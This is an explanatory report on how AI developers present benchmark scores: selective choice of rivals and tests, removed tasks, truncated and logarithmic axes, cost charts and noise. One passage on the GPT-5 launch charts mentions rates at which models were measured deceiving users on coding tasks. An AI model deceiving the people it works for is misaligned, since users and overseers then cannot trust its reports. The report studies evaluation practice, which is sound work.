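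On BenchCAD, which tests computer-aided design, Astra scored 95.9% and the best Claude model 84.3%. OpenAI states in a footnote that the Claude scores reflect Anthropic's modifications to the test, but not whether Astra took the modified test or the original. If both took the modified version, the scores are directly comparable. If Astra took the original and Anthropic's changes removed faulty tasks, Claude would probably score lower on the original, and Astra's lead would be larger than it looks. Astra is likely ahead given the 11.6-point gap, but readers can't tell by how much.

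OpenAI took the opposite, stricter approach to OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test. It refused to use the scores in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card because Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and some of the grading. It printed the official-settings score for Opus 5 and a dash for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had apparently tested under conditions that OpenAI did not accept. The same policy would have been reasonable on BenchCAD, but it would have left that row with no Claude scores unless OpenAI reran the tests.

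The tables have many more dashes, and OpenAI explains few of them. Of the 40 rows, 13 have no score for another company's model, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a score in only eight rows. OpenAI explains why the Fable models have no scores on three biology and chemistry tests, but not why Opus 5 and Gemini have none on the same tests.

OpenAI labels the tests in eight rows as internal. Astra scores highest in all eight, four of which include no rival model. This is weak evidence about how OpenAI chose its tests, because Astra also leads or stands alone in 26 of the other 32 rows. OpenAI printed five rows in which a Claude model beat Astra, including Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap is nearly eight points.

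Readers are less likely to notice a rival that has no column at all. In OpenAI's row for BrowseComp, a web research test, Astra scores 91.5% and the closest rival shown, Anthropic's Opus 5, scores 90.8%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 91.2%, which would have put it second. That score seems to come from Moonshot's own testing, so the comparison is rough, but many readers will come away thinking that only Anthropic is close to OpenAI on this test.

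### Grok 4.6 and the missing column

xAI's launch table compared Grok 4.6 with its predecessor Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. A footnote, which Onyx Digital Intelligence quotes, states that rivals' scores are "the best of self-reported or publicly available results." Onyx counted three wins for Grok, five for Fable 5 and two for Sol, and called the table unusually candid because xAI had put seven of its own defeats in it.

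The rule in the footnote favors rivals, because taking the best of several published scores raises a number by chance, just as taking the best of several effort settings does. xAI also compared Grok at "high" effort with rivals at their maximum. In the launch table, Grok scores 69.9% on CursorBench, a coding test, and Fable 5 leads with 70.5%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 70.8% for Grok at the higher "xhigh" setting, which would have given it a fourth win.

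The choice of columns is less candid. The card includes Opus 5 on all three tests that Grok won in the launch table.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 (card only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1753 | 1741 | 1728 | 1849 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 1577 | 1574 | 1502 | 1715 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 15.8% | 11.3% | 2.5% | 11.7% |

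The first two rows are ratings based on comparing pairs of answers, and Grok's leads over Fable 5 there are tiny. Opus 5 is well ahead of both, and would also have come first in at least four of the other seven rows. xAI may have left it out because Fable is Anthropic's flagship line and a table has room for only so many columns. But xAI had the Opus 5 scores, and anyone who read only the launch page would have thought Grok was the best model for office work.

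xAI names the organisation that ran nearly every capability test in the card. Datacurve ran DeepSWE, for example, and the company Cognition ran FrontierCode. This is much better than an unlabelled table, though an outside evaluator doesn't always mean equal conditions. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, Grok ran in xAI's own harness and each rival in its own company's. The evaluator isn't always an outsider either. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran CursorBench, and Cursor also helped to develop Grok 4.6 and supplied some of its training data. If that helped Grok, it didn't help enough to win the row at the setting xAI printed.

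Copying scores can also introduce mistakes. On the extended set of FrontierCode, Fable 5 has 63.6% in the launch table but 64.9% in the card. The card lists 63.6% as the score of Opus 5, so someone may have copied the wrong line. Grok scored 61.3%, so Fable 5 ranks above it either way.

### The human expert on MMLU

The 89.8% for "human experts" that Google set beside Gemini Ultra's MMLU score in 2023 is an estimate, not a score from experts who took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MMLU, based it on how well the 95th-percentile candidate does on the real exams that supplied some of the questions. For the US medical licensing exam, this was about 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made an educated guess. They also tested people without specialist training, recruited online, who scored 34.5%.

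The 89.8% therefore describes an imaginary panel with a very strong candidate for each of the 57 subjects. This is a demanding standard, since no individual could match it. But Gemini Ultra beat the panel by only 0.24 points, or about 34 questions, and the uncertainty in the estimate must be far larger than that. Google could fairly have said that the model scored about as well as the estimate for strong exam candidates, but it could not show that the model had surpassed them.

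ARC Prize's human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is a sounder measurement because real people played the games. It also compares models with the median successful player rather than the 95th percentile, so a claim that a model "beats humans" can refer to either standard.

### Tests that several developers share

Developers choose which tests to show as well as which rival models. To list the tests that matter to developers, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) collected the headline tables from five model releases in March and April 2026 for their paper *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and three from the Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. They merged different names for the same test and kept only tests that appeared in at least two of the five reports.

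Twelve of these shared tests went into a closer check by human reviewers:

| Area | Tests |
|---|---|
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench 2 |
| Using computers, websites and tools | OSWorld-Verified, BrowseComp, Toolathlon, τ²-bench (telecom) |
| Office and financial work | GDPval, Finance Agent |
| Hard questions | Humanity's Last Exam, IMO-AnswerBench, MMMU-Pro |

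A list like this goes out of date quickly. In September, only two of the twelve, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, appeared in the same form in OpenAI's Astra tables. OpenAI had moved to newer editions of OSWorld and Terminal-Bench and dropped the rest. xAI's table from the month before shares only three of its ten rows with OpenAI's, so a reader comparing Grok 4.6 with Astra from the two launch pages can use only an index from Artificial Analysis, DeepSWE and one half of FrontierCode.

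Popular tests can also be badly made. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 check each task's instructions, reference answers and grading code for faults, such as a grader that rejects correct answers. It reported major faults in 137 of 500 sampled questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 80 of GDPval's 220 tasks, but none in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench. When people checked 56 of its major findings across the twelve tests audited, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The model probably overstates the problem somewhat, but removing a quarter of its findings would still leave about a fifth of the sampled Humanity's Last Exam questions faulty.

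### Why MMLU disappeared

The first benchmark score Google showed for Gemini in 2023 was on MMLU. MMLU isn't among the 168 benchmarks in the audit by Wang and colleagues, and it was already missing from OpenAI's tables for GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later, Agarwal and Jain found no MMLU score for any of four leading models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

The usual explanation is saturation, meaning that the best models all score so highly that the test can no longer separate them. The developer of the Indian model Sarvam-105B reports 90.6% on MMLU, higher than Gemini Ultra's score. Agarwal and Jain also list Sarvam-105B at 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5.6 Sol has 94.1%, and at 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Opus 5 has 64.7%. MMLU therefore has little room left to show how much better the leading models are.

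Errors in the questions further reduce the room for improvement. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 re-check that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions. At that rate, the full test would have about 900 flawed questions, and a model could lose marks for answering them sensibly.

Agarwal and Jain warn that a developer might also leave out a test because of cost or because the result would look bad, and they are right that an empty cell doesn't show which reason applied. For MMLU, saturation is a much better explanation because all four developers dropped it. If one company had been hiding a weak score, the others would have had a reason to keep publishing theirs. MMLU is also still used where it separates models, as in StepFun's 2026 results for its base model.

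Strategy is a more plausible explanation when one company omits a test that its rivals still report. Neither xAI's launch table nor the contents list of its model card includes ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports a score of 67.1% for the model on that test at its highest effort setting, while OpenAI's table lists 92.5% for Sol and 90.4% for Opus 5. On ARC-AGI-3, Grok scored 2.11%. Although xAI may have wanted to concentrate on coding and office work, and did include other tests that Grok lost, a 25-point deficit on a well-known test would have stood out more than any other result on the page.

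Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives a DeepSWE score of 68.8%, which OpenAI and xAI passed over in favour of the leaderboard's figure. Agarwal and Jain mistakenly say that Anthropic publishes no DeepSWE score, and give this as one of their reasons for citing Opus 5 as an example of selective reporting.

### GPT-5 and the 23 missing tasks

A developer can also change what a test contains. GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified covers 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI wrote in the chart caption that it left out 23 problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure," but in the note under the detailed table it wrote that the problems "could not run" there. According to the caption, the tasks could run, but even a correct solution might fail, so a failure would be weak evidence about the model.

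The omission affects the score by a few points at most.

| Treatment of the 23 tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as OpenAI published | 74.9% | 69.1% |
| Counted as failures | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Counted as successes | 76.1% | 70.5% |

The middle row multiplies OpenAI's scores by 477/500. The last row counts the 23 tasks as successes and divides by 500. On a machine where all the tasks worked, GPT-5 would score between 71.5% and 76.1%, so it would be unfair to treat the lower figure as the real score that OpenAI was hiding.

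The omission hardly affects the comparison within OpenAI's table, because o3's score apparently leaves out the same tasks. GPT-5's lead over o3 is 5.8 points as published and about 5.5 if every missing task counts as a failure. The omission matters more for the claim that GPT-5 is state of the art, because Anthropic had reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 three months earlier. If that score covers all 500 tasks, GPT-5 was 2.2 points ahead by OpenAI's count but could have been 1.2 points behind if it failed every missing task.

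In the same post, OpenAI also changed the grader for MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation. OpenAI found that the usual grader, GPT-4o, often marked answers wrongly, and replaced it with o3-mini. This was probably an improvement, and it applied to every model in the table, but the scores are not comparable with those others obtained using the original grader.

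Removing bad tasks is good practice in principle. Anthropic did it on ProgramBench, and the audit suggests that many benchmarks need it. But OpenAI's list of 23 tasks missed some problems in SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI later stopped using the benchmark internally and gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. Neither task is on the list.

The ranking can also change depending on which tasks a tester removes. Wang and colleagues recalculated the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the tasks their auditor flagged for major or minor faults. The top three entries kept their places, but one agent fell from 5th to 13th and another rose from 15th to 7th. When they removed only the tasks with major faults, most entries moved by two places or fewer.

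That recalculation is fair because it removes the same tasks from every entry. OpenAI made the same recalculation possible for GPT-5 by publishing the names of all 23 omitted tasks, seven of which come from the plotting library matplotlib. Anyone who has a rival's results for each task can remove the same 23 and compare the two models on the other 477.

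## How do axes and scales change what a reader sees?

The same scores can give readers opposite impressions depending on where the vertical axis starts, whether the bars show successes or failures, and what goes on the horizontal axis. These choices don't change the scores, so checking the numbers won't reveal them.

### Bars that start at 60

GPT-6 Astra's 74.1% on DeepSWE is about 10% higher, in relative terms, than Claude Fable 5.1's 67.4%. OpenAI reported the two scores in a table, and the bar charts described here are hypothetical.

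If the vertical axis starts at zero, Astra's bar is 10% taller than Fable 5.1's. If the axis starts at 60, the chart shows only the part of each bar above 60, which is 14.1 units for Astra and 7.4 for Fable 5.1, so Astra's bar looks almost twice as tall. An axis that leaves out the bottom of the scale is called a truncated axis.

Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about information design, proposed a measure of this kind of exaggeration, which he called the lie factor:

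lie factor = size of the effect in the picture ÷ size of the effect in the data

Astra's bar is 91% taller in the picture and its score is 9.9% higher, so the lie factor is about 9. For two bars, if the lower score is a, the higher score is b and the axis starts at t, the effect in the picture is (b − a)/(a − t) and the effect in the data is (b − a)/a. Dividing the first by the second gives a/(a − t), which here is 67.4/7.4, or 9.1. The higher score cancels out, so the exaggeration depends only on the lower score and where the axis starts, and it grows as the two get closer.

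| Axis starts at | Astra's bar | Fable 5.1's bar | How much taller Astra's looks | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 10% | 1 |
| 50 | 24.1 | 17.4 | 39% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 65 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 279% | 28 |

Real charts have distorted differences more than the example in the last row. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2020) reproduces a Fox News chart that compared tax rates of 35% and 39.6% on an axis starting at 34%. The second bar is almost six times as tall as the first, and the lie factor is 35.

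Cutting off the top of the scale keeps bars in proportion but enlarges the gaps between them. SGR Law's *Misleading Advertising* describes a 2015 dispute over antiperspirant commercials whose graphs ran from 0 to 70% instead of 0 to 100%, and from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 10. The US advertising industry's self-regulator found that the graphs "dramatically overstate the performance differences". Bars on such axes still start at zero, so the lie factor is 1. But if the graph fills the same space on the screen, the gap between two bars is 43% larger in the first case and more than three times as large in the second. A benchmark chart that stops at 80% would also make a score of 74% look nearly perfect.

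### When a truncated axis is defensible

The usual argument against truncating an axis applies to bars, because a bar shows its value by its length. A dot or a line shows its value by its position, which stays correct against a labelled axis wherever the axis starts. Correll and colleagues quote several authorities who make this distinction. Alberto Cairo, who wrote *How Charts Lie*, advises starting at zero when height or length represents the value. Tufte recommends that a chart of change over time use a baseline that shows the data.

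Including zero on an axis can also mislead. Correll and colleagues reproduce a tweet from the magazine *National Review* that charts average global temperature on an axis from −10 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit. The warming since 1880 is almost invisible, although a rise of a degree or two matters a great deal.

An axis that starts at zero can make small differences between benchmark scores hard to see. In a 200-pixel-high chart of GPQA Diamond scores with such an axis, the bars for Astra (96.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (94.6%) would differ in height by about three pixels. A dot plot running from 90% to 100% would make the gap visible, which is reasonable if the gap is larger than the noise.

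For other benchmarks, zero isn't a meaningful starting point. On GDPval-AA v2, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, so it would be wrong to call Claude Opus 5, at 1849, "5% better" than Grok 4.6, at 1753, or to suggest this with bars that start at zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses scores about 25%, so a bar that starts at zero would reach a quarter of the full height even if the model knew none of the answers.

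### The same change as accuracy and as error rate

A gain near the top of a scale looks much bigger if the designer plots failures instead of successes, even when both axes start at zero, because the gain removes a larger share of the failures.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 provides real examples. The scores come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, and the failure columns are calculated from those scores.

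| Test | Success before | Success with GPT-5.2 | Failure before | Failure with GPT-5.2 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv (questions about scientific diagrams) | 80.3% | 88.7% | 19.7% | 11.3% | 43% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding things on a screen) | 64.2% | 86.3% | 35.8% | 13.7% | 62% |
| ChatGPT answers with no error | 91.2% | 93.8% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 30% |

OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 had halved error rates in image analysis and cut errors in answers by 30%. Error rates fell by about half on the two image tests together, but by less than half on CharXiv alone. The 30% figure is correct, but how large the improvement looks depends on what is plotted. GPT-5.2's bar would be only 3% taller than its predecessor's in a chart of error-free answers, and 30% shorter in a chart of answers with errors. Both charts would have a lie factor of 1, because the bars would be in proportion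 to the data.

Which version is more useful depends on the reader. For a company that gets 10,000 answers a day, the change means 620 faulty answers instead of 880, and the error rate shows that reduction directly. Someone who asks ten questions a day would see roughly one fewer faulty answer every four days.

When scores are near zero, comparing accuracy makes a gain look larger than comparing failure rates does, and the reverse is true near 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% in the official harness. Sol's score is almost 20 times as high, but it has only 7% fewer failures. A marketing department that can choose either measure can therefore nearly always find a large ratio.

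### What experiments on readers found

Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015), in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, tested how four distortions affect readers: a truncated axis, an inverted axis, quantities shown as areas, and a stretched line chart. Some of these make a difference look bigger or smaller than it is, while an inverted axis can reverse the message. Ezera (2016), writing for the chart-making company Infogram, reports that 330 people took part and that the effects were large. According to a course commentary, CMS633's *How Deceptive Are Deceptive Visualizations?*, the stretched line chart distorted people's answers most. This matters for charts of scores over time, because the chart's width affects how steep the progress looks. However, the study used only one pair of charts for each technique, so the ranking of the four may depend on the examples.

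Warning readers about a truncated axis does not help much. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019; published in a psychology journal in 2021) reports five studies in which 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after the researchers taught participants about truncation, and scores on a graph literacy test did not predict who would be affected. PhD students were misled too, though those in quantitative fields were slightly less affected when they had no warning.

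Correll and colleagues looked for a chart design that would protect readers from the effect of truncated axes, but found none. In their first experiment, 40 people rated the size of the change in 48 simple charts on a scale of 1 to 5. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points. The effect was about as large for line charts as for bar charts, which undercuts the advice that truncating the axis is safe in line charts. Most participants understood truncation, as 78% correctly answered a test question about it and 45% mentioned the altered axes without being asked.

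The second experiment, with 32 people, tested the claim that truncation is acceptable if the designer signals it. Some charts had a visible break in the bars, and others had bars that faded out towards the bottom. Neither design clearly reduced the exaggeration, though the overall difference between designs was of borderline statistical significance, so a small benefit is possible. In the third experiment, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. They still rated it as larger when the axis was truncated.

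The groups were small, and a shift of 0.36 on a five-point scale is modest, but several studies have now found that truncating an axis inflates readers' impressions.

*To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) tested whether truncated axes lead people to give wrong answers. Its 122 participants looked at pairs of bars showing a company's monthly profits in two years. When asked which month had the bigger difference, they did equally well with and without a truncated axis. When asked which month had the bigger percentage change, they did worse only if the axis started high enough to reverse the visual order, which lowered their chance of answering correctly by 12.5 percentage points, plus or minus about seven.

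Launch posts often use paired bars, with an old and a new model side by side for each test. Suppose a new model raises the score from 60% to 80% on test A and from 50% to 60% on test B. The gain on test A is larger both in points and as a percentage (33% against 20%). On an axis starting at 45, the bars for test A are 15 and 35 units tall and those for test B are 5 and 15, so the score seems to have tripled on test B and only a little more than doubled on test A. With these scores, test B appears to have the larger percentage gain whenever the axis starts above 40.

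The two kinds of result are consistent. A careful reader can work out the gap from a truncated chart, but it will still seem bigger than it is.

None of these four studies seems to have used AI benchmark charts. Correll and colleagues deliberately gave their charts no context, Long and Kay used profits, and the other two studies predate this kind of launch chart. Benchmark charts usually print the score next to the bar, which should help readers. The third experiment by Correll and colleagues suggests that knowing the values doesn't remove the exaggeration, but participants had to read the values off the axis, and nobody seems to have checked whether printed scores work better. AI models that summarise charts for people are no safeguard either, since *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) cites four studies in which models that can read images also misread misleading charts.

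One remedy is to make the chart interactive. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier, 2019) proposed a chart that shows the full scale by default and zooms in on the tops of the bars only while the reader asks for it. Developers could easily do this in a launch post, since it is a web page.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 produced the best-known errors in benchmark charts. The bars did not match their labels, which is a separate problem from truncated axes. Five minutes into the launch video, OpenAI showed a chart of SWE-bench Verified scores. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, lists its labels as 52.8% for GPT-5 without thinking, 74.9% with thinking, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o.

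FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that o3's 69.1% bar was the same height as GPT-4o's 30.8% bar, and that the 52.8% bar was taller than o3's. Both problems would occur if somebody drew o3's bar at GPT-4o's height and the others to scale. GPT-5's full bar would then be 2.4 times as tall as o3's, although its score was only 8% higher. By Tufte's formula, the lie factor would be about 17.

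About 25 minutes later, OpenAI showed a chart of how often the models deceived users, where a lower rate is better. For "coding deception", GPT-5 was labelled 50.0% and o3 47.4%, but o3's bar was roughly three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. This fits the bars, since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5. The error was therefore in a label, whereas the coding chart had correct labels and a wrongly drawn bar.

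Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the errors in the GPT-5 launch charts a "mega chart screwup". According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*, he wrote on Reddit that the numbers in the coding chart were accurate but "we screwed up the bar charts in the livestream overnight". He also said that the numbers on another slide were wrong, and blamed human error by people who were working late and very tired. OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post and added a note to the coding chart about the 477 tasks it covered. The original video was still on YouTube when PC Gamer wrote about it.

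Altman's explanation is believable because only the coding chart flattered GPT-5. The wrong label made GPT-5 look more deceptive than o3, which a company trying to mislead people would hardly have done. Still, the coding chart supported one of the main claims of the launch, and the mismatch was obvious enough that viewers spotted it the same day. The EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* treated the episode as a symptom of wider carelessness in how companies present evaluations, and also mentioned a complaint that Anthropic's charts for Claude Opus 4.1 had no error bars.

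### Logarithmic, unlabelled and dated horizontal axes

Many launch charts now plot scores against variables such as cost, tokens, time or release date, so the horizontal axis needs as much attention as the vertical one.

Each step on a linear axis adds the same amount, while each step on a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same amount, so on a logarithmic axis the distance from $1 to $10 equals the distance from $10 to $100. In November 2026, OpenAI put the cost of an average task on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam at $1.32 for GPT-6.2 Sol, $2.89 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $60.05 for Claude Fable 5.2. Here is where the three would fall on two hypothetical axes.

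| Model | Cost per task | Position on a linear axis from $0 to $60 | Position on a logarithmic axis from $1 to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.32 | 2% of the way across | 6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.89 | 5% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $60.05 | 100% | 89% |

The linear axis squeezes the two OpenAI models together at the left edge, although one costs more than twice as much as the other. The logarithmic axis separates them, but a reader who doesn't notice the scale might think Fable is about four times as expensive as Astra, when it is 21 times as expensive.

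Logarithmic axes suit computation because scores often rise by a similar amount each time computation is multiplied by the same factor, but readers need numbers on the axis to see how large that factor is. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it plotted the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam against the computation used in training and, in a second chart, against the computation used in answering. Both horizontal axes were labelled "log scale" but had no values, so readers could see that more computation helped, but not how much more each gain required. If a score climbs steadily over four intervals on such an axis, the last point might need 16 times the computation of the first (if each interval is a doubling) or 10,000 times (if each is a factor of ten). The larger increase would put the better score out of reach for most people.

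Three months later, ARC Prize published how much computation o3 used for each of its two ARC-AGI scores. Between the two, the score rose by roughly five points for each tenfold increase in computation.

A bar chart of successive models usually spaces them evenly, so it doesn't show how much time passed between releases. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, which had come out four months earlier. The Decoder called this "a jump of over 80 percent in just a month", but only GPT-5.1 was a month old. An axis with dates would show a gain of about 8 points a month, not 32.

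The designer of a chart with a date axis must decide when each result happened. For o3 on FrontierMath, a chart using the December 2024 preview score will show a quite different rate of progress from one using the released model's April 2025 score. As scores approach a benchmark's maximum, the line can also flatten and make progress look slower than it is.

### GPT-6.2 and the price of a point

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 with charts of score against cost. Such charts usually have a point for each reasoning effort setting and a line joining each model's points. Higher points have better scores, and points further left have lower costs. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, an article on a Polish technology site, gives the scores and costs per task from six of OpenAI's charts.

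| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 72.8% at $60.05 | 78.3% at $2.89 | 73.0% at $1.32 |
| AutomationBench (business processes) | 51.4% at $4.64 | 52.4% at $0.83 | 41.2% at $0.21 |
| BenchCAD Core (computer-aided design) | 83.5% at $50.77 | 82.5% at $5.43 | 73.1% at $1.60 |
| FrontierCode (changes to existing code) | 45.6% at $44.70 | 44.2% at $5.97 | 43.8% at $1.29 |
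| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | 7.2% at $39.84 | 15.0% at $6.35 | 11.1% at $1.92 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 73.3% at $45.21 | 77.1% at $7.15 | 68.0% at $2.21 |

Fable 5.2 has the best score on BenchCAD and FrontierCode, and a bar chart would show it ahead of Astra by 1.0 and 1.4 points. In a chart of score against cost, it is at almost the same height as Astra but far to the right, because it costs nine times as much on BenchCAD and seven times as much on FrontierCode. Many readers will conclude that Fable is well behind, which is correct if they pay by the token but not if they want the best available answer.

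The blogger Zvi noticed that the best scores of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similar in most of the charts, and that OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price. He thought OpenAI had picked the charts to look this way, and called the first one, for Agents' Last Exam, "the most comical and extreme". This chart supports the claim in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.

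IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared Astra's score at "xhigh" effort with Fable's at its maximum. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. Fable's average would be 67.4% if it had scored zero on those nine tasks and 74.8% if it had earned full marks on them. Astra's 78.3% is higher in both cases, so the exclusion doesn't change the ranking.

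The effort setting matters more, because the highest setting often adds a lot of cost for a small gain. It can make a model look expensive even if its users would normally choose a lower setting. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 scores 65 at maximum effort, three points ahead of Astra. Zvi reports that at xhigh it scores 62, the same as Astra. Comparing Fable's cost at maximum effort with Astra's at xhigh therefore partly measures the price of those three extra points. Astra would probably still be much cheaper at equal settings, since OpenAI's charts show its models ahead on price across the whole range, but the "5% of the cost" figure applies to only one pair of settings.

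The harness can also change the score plotted for a model. HK01's *OpenAI推GPT-6.2 Astra及Sol 效能升成本降 更首達自我改進門檻*, from a Hong Kong news site, reports that Fable's Terminal-Bench Science score came from Artificial Analysis, which ran the model in mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic had reported 74.6% in its own product, Claude Code, at maximum effort. Using that score would cut Astra's lead from 3.8 points to 2.5. OpenAI disclosed the difference in a note.

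Cost is an estimate that depends on the price list. GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and its price for cached input (text the provider has already processed) is 60% lower. The cost per task on Artificial Analysis's index fell from $6.24 to $4.00, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The 20% cut alone would have brought it to about $5, so the rest presumably came from cheaper cached input and fewer tokens. A company can therefore move its model to the left on every cost chart by cutting its prices, which also makes charts from earlier launches out of date.

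Price per token and cost per task also differ. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 on eight of 13 benchmarks "despite costing about 50% less". Buntz's *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (2026) specified that Opus 5's token price was half of Fable 5's. A model with half the token price that uses twice as many tokens costs the same per task, so readers can't tell from a table of scores and token prices whether a task costs less.

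### What a single bar leaves out

With these caveats, score-against-cost charts improve on bar charts. A bar shows only one point on a model's curve, normally the most expensive, so readers can't see whether a cheaper setting would do nearly as well or whether two models' ranking changes as the budget grows.

Bar charts of scores are especially uninformative when models are close to the top of a test. In OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of about $18,800. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100.0% for $4,100, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for $1,500. The bars would be nearly identical, although the newer Astra cost 78% less than the older one and Sol was cheaper still. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles, at roughly 390 times lower cost than the preview version of o3 from a year before. A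 bar chart would show only a gain of about three points over o3's best score of 87%.

A cost axis can also show that a model is no longer worth choosing. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra, but costs $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. The two look equally good in a bar chart of scores. In a chart of score against cost, Astra lies directly to the right of Sol, and on this evidence there is little reason to choose it. The useful models are those on the frontier, where no other model is both cheaper and better. Fable 5.2 is on the frontier as well as Sol, because no other model on the index reaches 65.

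Developers can also plot scores against time, which can give a different picture from cost. In its post about GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that one of its models came within a point of Fable 5 while taking 61% less time and costing roughly half as much. A programmer waiting for an answer might look only at the time, and a company running tasks overnight only at the cost.

### When the developer redraws the chart

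Because a cost chart combines so many settings, a developer can change the picture by changing the method. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 5. Its launch post included a chart of score against cost on BrowseComp, a web research test, on which Sonnet 5 lagged behind Claude Opus 4.8. Schmalbach's *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* describes how Anthropic later replaced the chart. The cost axis ended at about $10 on the first chart and at $50 on the second. On the longer axis, Sonnet 5's curve seemed likely to reach Opus 4.8's level at a high enough cost.

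Anthropic said in a note on the post that the first chart had used a simpler method that underestimated Sonnet 5, and that the new one followed the setup in the model's system card, with a budget of 10 million tokens, compaction and a way for the model to call tools from within code. This explanation may well be right, since a larger budget and better handling of long histories raised scores in other tests too, as OpenAI found with its own models on ARC-AGI-3.

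Schmalbach objects that Anthropic removed the first chart. He thinks it should have kept both charts and provided the data and a dated account of what had changed. His claim that Anthropic "tampered with" the evidence goes too far, because Anthropic announced the correction. But he is right that readers could no longer compare the two charts without old screenshots, so they could not tell how much of Sonnet 5's improvement came from the new method and how much from an axis five times as long.

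## Is the difference between two models larger than the noise?

A bar chart drawn to scale can still show a lead that would disappear if someone reran the test. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE. Whether that lead is meaningful depends on how much the two scores vary by chance, which researchers call noise.

### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its makers could have written, and Sol might have done better on a different selection. The choice of tasks is therefore one source of noise.

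A model's answers also vary between runs of the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on ordinary business software and resets the software to the same state before each run. On one expense-claim task, a Qwen model from Alibaba scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while Google's Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Averaging over many tasks greatly reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

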